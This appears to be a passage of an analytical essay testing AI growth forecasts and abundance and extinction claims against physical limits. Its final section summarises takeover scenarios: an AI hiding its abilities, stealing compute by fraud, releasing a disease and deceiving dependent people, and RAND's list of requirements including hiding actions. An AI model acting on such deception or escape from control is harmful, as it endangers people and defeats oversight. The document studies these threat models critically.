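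The low and middle ceilings on chip efficiency are 25 and 100 times the present level, which is roughly what conventional designs allow. The high ceiling is a million times the present level, close to the Landauer limit. For power, the low ceiling is a tenth of the world's present electricity use, the middle is all the energy people use today, and the high is a hundred times that total, a level at which waste heat becomes dangerous.

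Each factor follows the logistic curve, so its growth rate falls to half when it reaches half its ceiling. The table gives the year of that slowdown in brackets.

| Factor | End of 2026 | Growth a year | Low ceiling | Middle ceiling | High ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1 | 3× | 6 (2028) | 1,000 (2033) | 10¹² (2052) |
| FLOP/J | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.4× | 4 × 10¹³ (2036) | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ (2040) | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ (2068) |
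| Power in watts | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8× | 3 × 10¹¹ (2030) | 2 × 10¹³ (2038) | 2 × 10¹⁵ (2045) |

With the middle ceilings, effective compute grows 7.6× a year at first. Software levels off in the early 2030s, and growth drops to about 2.5× a year or less. Effective compute eventually stops growing at 67 million times its present level.

These dates assume no other limits. Suppose instead that chip production becomes a bottleneck and total computing power grows only 1.56× a year. Chips still become 1.4× as efficient each year, so electrical power use grows only 1.1× a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that software progress also slows, in proportion to the growth of computing power, because researchers need chips for experiments. That would reduce software growth from 3× to 1.7× a year.

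| Ceilings | Growth by the end of 2036 at present rates | Growth with the chip bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 800× | 200× |
| Middle | 5 million× | 11,000× |
| High | 610 million× | 17,000× |
| None | 610 million× | 17,000× |

With the bottleneck in place, removing the middle ceilings would raise the ten-year result by only about 50%, while removing the bottleneck would multiply it by more than 400. The high ceilings make no difference in the first decade in either column. Only the low ceilings, especially the one for software, would matter much in a decade of slow chip production.

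### Which assumption matters most?

The next table starts from the middle ceilings and present growth rates, which give 5 million, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Growth by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Software ceiling | 6 to 10¹² | 32,000× to 310 million× |
| Growth of power | 1.1× to 2.3× a year | 65,000× to 13 million× |
| Power ceiling | 3 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹⁵ watts | 220,000× to 8 million× |
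| Efficiency ceiling | 25 to 1 million times the present level | 3 million× to 7 million× |
| Growth of software | 2× to 10× a year | 2.7 million× to 5.3 million× |

The software ceiling affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. When only one value is changed at a time, the growth rate of software seems unimportant, but only because software gets close to its 1,000-fold ceiling within ten years regardless. With the trillionfold ceiling, growth of 10× a year instead of 2× would multiply the result by about ten million.

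The result also depends on how growth slows. The logistic curve slows growth only near the ceiling, but *GATE* reduces the growth rate in proportion to the orders of magnitude that remain. Software that is halfway from 1 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, at about 32, therefore already grows at half speed. With this rule, the middle case gives 130,000 instead of 5 million. No data yet show which rule fits AI better.

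### From computing power to the economy

*GATE* extends the calculation from effective compute to economic output. Epoch AI describes its core as a feedback loop in which investment pays for computing power to train and run AI systems that automate work. The extra output then funds more investment.

An imaginary planner runs this economy to give people as much consumption as possible over the long term, with later consumption counting for less. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner also divides computing power between training and inference. Users set the starting values, growth parameters and ceilings, and the model calculates training runs, automation, investment and growth for each year.

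By default, AI can automate 10% of work tasks until the largest training run passes about 10³⁰·⁶ effective FLOP. After that, the share rises steadily with each order of magnitude:

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − 30.6)/5.9

C is the effective compute of the largest run, and the share reaches 100% at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP. That figure comes from a 2020 study that compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. (Extra inference can replace some of the training.)

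The worked example can supply C. With today's software, a training run the size of Grok 4's would count as about 4.5 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP in *GATE*'s units. If the largest run grows as fast as total effective compute, AI could automate 10% of tasks at the end of 2036 with the low ceilings, 68% with the middle ones and 99% with the high ones. But *GATE* allows the requirement for full automation to be anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and varying only that requirement changes the result with the middle ceilings from 100% to 29%.

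The last step turns automated tasks into output:

output = constant × (labour tasks)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

In the model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with a default elasticity of substitution of 0.61 and an allowed range of 0.17 to 0.83. If AI becomes infinitely productive at 90% of tasks while capital stays the same and nobody changes jobs, output rises tenfold with the default elasticity. It rises by only a third at the low end of the range and 1,800-fold at the high end.

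*GATE* also limits the amount of computing the planet can sustain. If Q is the total capacity of all AI hardware, the usable part is

usable computing = Q/(1 + Q/L)

where L is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. Epoch AI assumed that computing could release 1% of the heat the Earth radiates, about 80 times present human energy use. The cap is probably about 16 times too high, because it uses the efficiency limit for 4-bit numbers while the model's starting hardware works with 16-bit numbers. But today's chips perform only about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year. At 2.5× annual growth they would need 20 years to reach the cap, and correcting it would bring the date forward by only three.

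Epoch AI reports that the model's economy grows during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) conclude in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges more easily than expected and that much larger investments in AI would be worthwhile.

### Task length under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues forecast a single capability, METR's time horizon. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon for a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research and training compute also grew steadily. Their model has two equations:

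horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is software efficiency and E is the computing power that goes into experiments. A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E, with growth measured in orders of magnitude. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, then

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

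where γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. They estimate it at 0.454, so ten times more effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon, which would then double every 14 months.

OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. On that path, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than without the slowdown. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If progress fell to half speed at the end of 2028, a milestone due at the end of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the end of 2031 would arrive three years late.

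One test of the model compared small and large versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families across about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off slightly at the top of that range. If the levelling off is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven, but two families are not enough to settle whether it is.

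The forecast also assumes that research depends on compute and not on the number of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion from software alone. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human staff make little difference. Large numbers of AI researchers could make a much larger difference if they can do without large experiments.

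### Caps that rule out runaway growth

Jafari and colleagues turn limits on power and data transfer into a ceiling on the speed of improvement:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × σ × (bits processed per second)

I is capability, Φ(I) describes how existing capability helps produce more, and σ is the capability gained per bit. The number of bits per second is the smallest of three limits: the Landauer limit for the available power, memory speed and data transfer speed. Data shortages are modelled separately, through their effect on how much existing capability speeds up further growth, and synthetic data count for less than real data.

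Caps on power and bandwidth rule out runaway growth if Φ grows no faster than I, but not if it grows like I². Any conclusion that the caps prevent runaway growth therefore depends on an assumption about how strongly capability feeds back on itself. Nobody has measured σ either, so knowing a data centre's electricity use is not enough to calculate the ceiling.

Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the feedback from past data by finding the exponent p in dI/dt ∝ I^p, where I is capability and a value of p above 1 would be a warning. The result depends on how the tests are scaled, although they say it does not. Since late 2024 the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year, which gives p = 0, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, which gives p = 1.

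The test would also need a lot of data. By Jafari and colleagues' formula, if the noise in growth rates is as large as the spread in capability, a 90% chance of telling p = 1.2 from p = 1 requires about 210 independent measurements. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to METR's results for 15 models. Jafari and colleagues did not fit any data.

### Criticism and replies

None of these models has data from an economy in which machines do most of the work, so their builders have to extend relationships from the past decade to conditions that may be quite different. *GATE*'s default run had world output growing 23% in 2027, according to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. That would require world growth to rise almost eightfold within a year. The early surge may arise partly because the model's planner knows exactly what AI will be able to do and invests accordingly. Optional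 settings can make the planner uncertain or lower the returns to research.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, had nearly the opposite complaint, that even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than Greenblatt's median forecast. Greenblatt thought its assumptions amounted to "ignoring superhuman performance". In *GATE*, bigger training runs are useful mainly because they widen the range of human tasks that AI can do, so training stops once AI can do them all. This makes the model unsuitable for studying what happens after that point. Both complaints could be right, since a model can be too fast in 2027 and too slow later.

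The economist Ben Golub, another reviewer, focused on the elasticity of substitution, which *GATE* keeps constant. AI that now helps experienced workers may later manage or replace them, and Golub suspected that many results could change if the elasticity varied over time or across the economy. The 1,800-fold result at one end of the elasticity's range suggests that this problem is serious. Golub still recommended publication, because explicit equations give people "a starting point to argue about".

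The inputs also depend on one another more than the equations allow. In the worked example, software improves at a set rate unless someone changes it by hand, and a power shortage doesn't lead to more efficient chips. *GATE* links the inputs through a shared budget but leaves out data, which, according to its paper, could make the model predict automation too early. It also leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which could make predicted growth too slow. Including that research would often produce hyperbolic growth, and the model would then need explicit limits on energy, heat and raw materials. The two omissions bias the predictions in opposite directions, but nobody knows whether they cancel out.

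### Checking a model before its final date

A ten-year forecast is more useful if some of its numbers can be checked after two years. In the worked example, AI chips would draw about 97 gigawatts at the end of 2028 at current growth rates, but only 37 with the chip bottleneck. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and data centre power should be accurate enough to distinguish the two cases. The forecast of software growth is harder to check, since estimates of the current rate range from 2× to 50× a year.

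The 2033 time-horizon forecast cannot be checked until someone builds much longer tests. A month of work is about 170 hours, ten times the longest horizon that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May 2026. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the gap between forecasts of AI's economic effects to three testable disagreements, including whether AI's failures at seemingly simple tasks are temporary or a lasting obstacle to automation.

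Forecasters can also run a model from a past date and compare its results with what happened. The computing power of AI chips sold grew sixfold in 2023. Growth at that rate would have produced a 36-fold increase over the next two years, but the actual increase was about sixfold. The *GATE* paper cites a more successful case. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that human vision had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the day. At the pace of Moore's law, closing that gap would take until about 2016, and computer vision became impressive around then. But one success chosen in hindsight is weak evidence for the method.

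A forecast is easier to check if it includes a range and the binding constraint for each part of that range. The worked example would then read: "By the end of 2036, effective compute will be 11,000 times today's level if chip production is the constraint, and 5 million times if software reaches its ceiling first." If the forecast turns out to be wrong, readers can tell which assumption to examine.

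## Which promises of abundance do the limits constrain?

The table sets five promises about AI against the limits that apply to them.

| Promise | What it would take | Comparison with the limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI work for a millionth of the price in ten years | Operations 58 times cheaper, software 18,000 times more efficient | Conventional chips have enough room to improve, but software may not | Allowed, perhaps slowed |
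| Material comfort for ten billion people | 100 terawatts | 5% of the level at which waste heat becomes dangerous | Allowed, slowed by construction |
| 50 to 100 years of medical progress in a decade | New treatments reaching patients within about five years | Approval alone typically takes seven or eight | Slowed |
| Endless growth in energy use on Earth | More power every year | Waste heat sets a ceiling | Ruled out |
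| An end to all scarcity | More of goods whose supply is fixed | Nobody can make more of them | Ruled out |

### Cheap thinking

Genewein and colleagues use the term "Cognitive Industrialization" for a future in which the mental work that today's AI can do becomes a commodity, sold cheaply by many interchangeable suppliers. They estimate that costs fall fourfold a year, which would cut the cost of a billion-dollar workload to $954 after ten years. This estimate is slightly cautious, because its two factors, 1.5 for hardware and 3 for software, multiply to 4.5, which would cut the cost to $294.

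The hardware factor is well supported. Epoch AI found that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, although the gains came in jumps. Prices have fallen faster than the fourfold estimate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. But prices also fall when sellers accept lower profits, which cannot continue for a decade.

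Electricity would not keep the price up. It makes up about a tenth of the cost of running an AI chip, or $100 million of the $1 billion. If chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, they will use 29 times less energy per operation after ten years, which is well within the hundredfold improvement that conventional designs may allow. With the software gains as well, the cost of electricity would fall to about $190.

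The 18,000-fold gain in software is more doubtful. If software can improve only 1,000-fold, the middle ceiling in the worked example, the workload will cost about $17,000 after ten years. With the low ceiling, a sixfold improvement, it will cost $2.9 million.

Lower prices for today's work also do not make the newest models cheap. The largest training runs use about five times as much arithmetic each year, while the price of arithmetic falls by a third, so the cost of the largest run more than triples. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Anthropic's spending on computing is still growing fourfold a year, even though the cost of a fixed workload is supposed to fall about as fast. At those rates, each year's budget would buy about 16 times as much of today's work as the previous year's.

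The promise is thus strongest for work that existing models already do well. Genewein and colleagues imagine that anyone could spend a few dollars to launch a run like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If such a run costs a million dollars today and the cost falls fourfold each year, it would cost about $4 after nine years.

There would be enough energy for everyone to have such help. Suppose each of ten billion people had an AI that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the brain. This would take about 200 times as many AI chips as the world has now. At today's efficiency, those chips would draw 6 terawatts, almost a third of human energy use. At the estimated efficiency limit for conventional chips, the same computation would take about 60 gigawatts, twice what AI chips draw now.

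### Comfort for ten billion people

The average American uses about 10 kilowatts, counting fuel, industry and transport as well as electricity at home. If ten billion people each used that much, they would use 100 terawatts, five times what humanity uses now. Even if all of it came from sources that add heat to the planet, the extra heat would be 0.2 watts per square metre, which would warm the Earth by about 0.15 °C, including feedbacks such as extra water vapour.

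People can also live well on less. José Goldemberg and colleagues argued in 1985 that about one kilowatt per person could cover far more than basic needs if everyone used efficient technology. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) reviews later estimates of the minimum energy needed. Many are much lower than earlier ones, partly because they count only a restricted set of needs. The paper also cites an estimate that a decent standard of living takes 3 to 14 tonnes of materials per person per year, with a central case of 6 tonnes. For ten billion people, the central case comes to 60 billion tonnes a year, compared with the roughly 100 billion tonnes the world already extracts.

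Today's solar panels could supply the 100 terawatts from 2.7 million square kilometres, about the area of Argentina and less than 2% of the world's land. Building them is harder than finding the space. The additional 80 terawatts equal the output of 80,000 one-gigawatt power stations. Adding that much in 30 years would require about 2,700 gigawatts a year, more than a hundred times the pace of the American gas boom of the 2000s. Robots that build more robots could make that possible. If energy supply grew by 30% a year, it would increase fivefold in six years. At 3% a year, the same increase would take 54 years.

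Even then, comfort for all would depend on who received the energy. The world already uses about 2.4 kilowatts per person, more than twice Goldemberg's figure, yet hundreds of millions of people have no electricity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI could bring very rapid growth and extreme inequality. He expects that if AI permanently reduces demand for labour, many people will need long-term income support, which governments could pay for by taxing AI companies or capital gains.

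Such taxes would do little for countries without AI companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Amodei in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), pointed out that poor countries have usually caught up by combining underused labour with foreign capital and know-how. That method stops working if labour is no longer scarce. Amodei suggested philanthropy, and building data centres and AI-driven drug companies in Africa. But a data centre employs few people, so local people would benefit only if they owned part of it or their government taxed it.

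### A century of medical progress in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. "Powerful AI" here means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects the results to include preventing Alzheimer's disease, reducing cancer cases and deaths by at least 95%, and doubling the human lifespan to 150 years.

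The prediction depends on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that more talent could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

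Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others. The essay lists five factors that limit what more intelligence can achieve, and suggests that AI could gradually find ways around some of them:

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Experiments on cells that replace those on animals |
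| Need for data | Physicists lack the measurements to choose between theories | A bigger particle accelerator, built sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | None in general |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | Better trial rules |
| Physical laws | The speed of light, the minimum energy for erasing a bit | None |

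Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put the first factor into a formula:

total time = compressible time / speed-up + fixed time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and 3 months of waiting for biological processes. If AI makes the mental work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold gain, but 3 of those months are waiting. If 12 of the original 36 months were waiting, even infinitely fast AI could only make the project three times faster.

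Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior researchers whether speed-ups of this size were realistic. Nearly all thought them too high for designing and running experiments, though several found them plausible for writing papers and getting ethics approval. One pointed out that measuring an effect three months after treatment takes three months. Eight people's opinions from 2025 are weak evidence about much stronger AI, but the researchers knew from their own projects how long such waiting takes.

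A fixed delay does not rule out Amodei's prediction, because many projects can wait at the same time. Suppose discoveries come ten times as fast from the day powerful AI arrives, and each takes D years to reach patients. For the first D years, patients receive only treatments that were already on the way, at the old rate. After ten years they will have received

D + 10 × (10 − D)

years' worth of progress at the old rate. With a delay of one year, the total is 91 years' worth. To reach 50, the delay has to be less than about five and a half years. In the 2026 essay, Amodei says that drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, which gives only 28 to 37 years' worth. The formula also assumes that no discovery depends on how an earlier one worked in patients. With an eight-year delay, there would be time for only one such round in the decade.

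Much therefore depends on how much trials can speed up. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the effect. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that better drugs make a trial more likely to succeed but don't make it faster. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Tests in rats predict the effect of osteoporosis drugs so well that 84% of large final trials succeed, compared with 58% for drugs in general. But fractures are rare, so these trials still follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years. They cost $500 million to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

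Teslo is right that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial, but a larger effect does. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 330 fractures to have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that prevents 30% of fractures. For a drug that prevents 80%, it needs fewer than 20. Very effective drugs could therefore have much smaller or shorter trials, as long as the benefit appears quickly and regulators do not need years of safety data.

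Amodei and Teslo both want regulators to accept more early signs of benefit, such as higher bone density rather than fewer fractures. Getting bone density accepted took 12 years, mostly because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) proposes asking what uncertainty each trial would resolve. A near copy of an approved drug may need no new trial of its effectiveness, but a drug that acts on an untested cause of Alzheimer's does need one.

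The tenfold rate of discovery is uncertain too. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology experiments, takes up to a week. One laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined its experiment. Researchers can shorten some of these delays, for example by using a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in less than half the time of the standard laboratory species.

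For cancer, the shortage of data may matter more than the speed of experiments. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) points out that cancer is more than 200 different diseases, with no dataset comparable to the protein data used to train AlphaFold. Biologists cannot follow everything inside one tumour cell over time, because measuring its contents kills it. More computing power would not supply these missing measurements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2025 that AI might find a cure with 10 gigawatts of computing power. AI data centres now use about 30 gigawatts, although very little of that goes to cancer research.

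A lifespan of 150 is the only item on Amodei's list that nobody could confirm within the decade. If a treatment arrived in 2036, a 75-year-old who took it would not turn 150 until 2111.

### Growth without end

A comfortable life for ten billion people would use only a twentieth of the energy that the Earth can safely turn into heat. The safe limit is 200 kilowatts per person, 20 times what an American uses now. Energy use would grow from the comfortable level to that limit in about a century at 3% a year, or in 11 years at 30%.

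### Goods that stay scarce

Some goods would stay scarce even with unlimited energy. In the 1970s the economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods, because their value depends on others not having them. Only a tenth of people can be in the richest tenth, whatever the average income. If ten families want the only house on a lake and all their incomes rise tenfold, the price will probably rise about tenfold too, and nine families still won't get the house.

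Land is scarce in this way when people want a particular place. Suppose 1% of ten billion people each wanted a 100-square-metre flat in Manhattan. The flats would cover the whole island, including its streets and parks, to a height of about 170 storeys. Robots might be able to build that, but it would no longer be the Manhattan people wanted to live in.

The supply of human attention is also fixed. Ten billion people have about 160 billion waking hours a day, and nobody can receive more than the average without someone else receiving less. AI can provide conversation, teaching and an audience in almost any quantity, which is enough for someone who wants company or advice but not for someone who wants the attention of a particular person.

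If positional goods take up 20% of spending and their supply is fixed, total output can rise at most fivefold under the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, even if everything else becomes free. People can ease some of this scarcity by wanting different things. A town with a choir, a chess club and a football team offers three kinds of status instead of one, and a virtual lake may satisfy a family that mainly wanted the view.

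## Which extinction claims do the limits constrain?

The claim that AI could cause human extinction usually has four steps: AI becomes far more capable than people, does so too fast for anyone to correct it, turns its ability into physical power, and uses that power to kill everyone. A limit would defeat the claim only if it blocked every way of completing a necessary step. Most steps can be completed in several ways, and a commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* noted that one loophole is enough.

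### How far above human level?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that physics allows intelligence far beyond the human brain's. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about 100 times a second at most. Even if a machine needed 1,000 switches in a row to match one firing, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

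Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a forecast. Real systems spend much of their time reading memory and exchanging data. A model with a trillion parameters writes about 125 tokens a second on current chips, roughly 40 times as fast as a person talks.

*Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* argues that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same amount of intelligence. It equates the range of human IQs, roughly 90 points, with two orders of magnitude of training compute. An IQ of 3,000, a number that sometimes comes up in online discussions, would then take 64 orders of magnitude more than an average person's. This is twice what Forethought allowed even with all the Sun's energy. But a gain of nine orders of magnitude, the more cautious estimate, would still add about 400 points. (IQ tests compare people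 with one another, so scores this high are only a loose analogy.)

The number of AI systems could matter as much as how intelligent each one is. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the world's AI chips already have the raw computing power of about 50 million brains. With software as efficient as the brain's, these chips could do the mental work of a large country's workforce, day and night, without exceeding any physical limit.

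### A leap within days or hours

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell attributes to Yudkowsky a scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself, develops powerful nanotechnology and kills everyone "within a matter of days or even hours". Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaZero, which overtook all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that AlphaZero did this by playing far more games than any person could, using 5,000 specialised chips. A computer can also simulate Go perfectly, but it can't simulate most of the world that way.

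Cannell's best-known argument against the leap is that the brain is already close to the efficiency limit for conventional hardware. This would matter if the leap depended on better chips. But one commenter pointed out that an AI can rewrite its software without changing its chips, so the brain's energy use is a poor guide to how far software could improve. Another commenter added that an AI slightly smarter than people could also design better hardware, and that this would be dangerous enough. Cannell replied that new hardware takes time to build, which is a good argument against a leap within days but not against one within years.

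On software, Cannell argues that evolution and human researchers both arrived at neural networks, so a vastly better design probably doesn't exist. Cannell concedes this argument is "softer and less quantitative". It also doesn't show that today's training methods are close to the best, and researchers are still improving them quickly.

Training time is a stronger objection, because an AI that redesigns its own network has to train the new version. Cannell estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and perhaps ten times as much for each level above that. In 2023 all the world's high-end AI chips together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. The table adds figures for late 2026, assuming chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

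| Size of training run | All high-end AI chips in 2023 | Colossus 2 | All AI chips in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 day | 2 days | 1.4 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 days | 19 days | 14 hours |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 100 days | 6 months | 6 days |

The last column is unrealistic because an AI could hardly take over every chip unnoticed, and chips scattered around the world exchange data too slowly to train one large model efficiently. A leap within hours would therefore require training methods that need far less computation than today's.

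Finding such methods takes experiments. A millionfold gain in efficiency is 20 doublings, so achieving it in a day would allow 72 minutes per doubling. In that time, Colossus 2 could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for about eight training runs the size of GPT-3's but only 0.5% of the compute used to train Grok 4. A gain this fast is possible only if small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, and researchers disagree about whether they do. The same gain would take 20 weeks if each doubling took a week, or 20 months if each took a month.

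No law of physics rules out a leap within a day, but it would require several unlikely things at once. A leap over months is much easier to defend. A commenter on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* expected the step from human level to superintelligence to take weeks, and very likely less than a year.

The extinction claim also doesn't depend on AI capabilities leaping within days. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the book's fictional scenario, which takes years. An AI hides its abilities, obtains computing power by fraud and theft, and releases a slow disease that only it can partly treat. As institutions collapse, people give it more and more computing power in the hope of a cure, while it builds robots to replace them. People fail to stop the AI because it has deceived them and they depend on it, not because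 they run out of time.

### Machines that copy themselves

Nanotechnology could, in theory, turn intelligence into physical power very quickly. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an early theorist of the field, warned that tiny machines that feed on living things and copy themselves could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People later called this the "grey goo" problem. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast it could happen.

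Freitas estimated that the simplest such machine would need about 70 million atoms and at least 100 seconds to copy itself, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing else slowed them down, the descendants of one machine could use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours. Wind would take roughly a month to carry them around the world from a single starting point, though they could spread faster from several.

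Heat is a tighter limit, because building complicated molecules releases energy that warms the Earth. Freitas calculated the shortest time for the last doubling, when most of the building happens, as

t = E/(4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

E is the energy released, R the Earth's radius, ε a measure of how well the surface radiates, T its temperature and P the sunlight it absorbs. The term in brackets is the extra heat a warmer Earth can radiate.

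| Energy released per kilogram | Last doubling with 4 °C of warming | Last doubling at the boiling point of water |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 19 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 58 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas considered 100 megajoules the most likely figure. At that figure, machines that worked faster would produce more heat and be easier to detect. Freitas concluded that a slow attack would take about 20 months, long enough to mount a defence.

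That estimate is probably too long. The calculation assumes that the last doubling releases 5 × 10²³ joules, but by Freitas's own figures, burning the entire biosphere would yield only about 10²³ joules. At the same level of warming, the Earth could shed that much heat in about four months. The extra heat would still be obvious. It would be about 19 watts per square metre, nearly five times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

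The trade-off also assumes that the machines are inefficient. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, although Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Machines that floated in the air and ran on sunlight would give little warning through heat. In Freitas's example, they go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking most of it in about three and a half hours, so defenders would have to find them earlier by sampling the air.

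A warning is useful only if someone can act on it, and Freitas and Ralph Merkle accept in their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that effective defences would take a lot of work to develop and deploy. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about nanotechnology, objected that a defensive shield of self-replicating machines would itself be too dangerous to use.

Chemists have disputed whether machines like these could exist. Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that a molecular assembler's fingers would be too thick to place single atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that the machinery in living cells builds complicated molecules without fingers. Cannell calls nanotechnology "probably mostly a pipe dream", because cells are already close to the physical limits for tiny self-copying machines. Genewein and colleagues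 also warn against assuming that a superintelligence could reshape matter at will with nanobots.

If Cannell is right, nobody will build anything much better than a cell. But ordinary organisms can cause extinctions. A fungus that people spread around the world has probably wiped out about 90 species of frogs and other amphibians.

### The RAND study

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The three researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They counted only complete extinction, since a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population.

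They examined three routes, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusions:

| Route | Why it is hard to kill everyone | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too spread out, and some farmland would escape the fallout | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pandemic | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000, and some communities would isolate themselves | Possible, but the researchers could not say how likely |
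| Powerful greenhouse gases | Someone would have to make hundreds of millions of tonnes without anyone stopping them | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear |

The greenhouse gas route may therefore refute the original hypothesis. The researchers also noted that combining routes would make extinction more likely and that a small group of survivors could die out in a later natural disaster.

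According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human help. The last is a serious obstacle at present, because the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would soon stop working if most people died.

Robots could gradually remove that obstacle. Suppose self-maintaining machines started with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity and doubled once a year, the best-supported estimate for an economy run entirely by machines. They would match today's industry in ten years, though an AI might need much less to survive.

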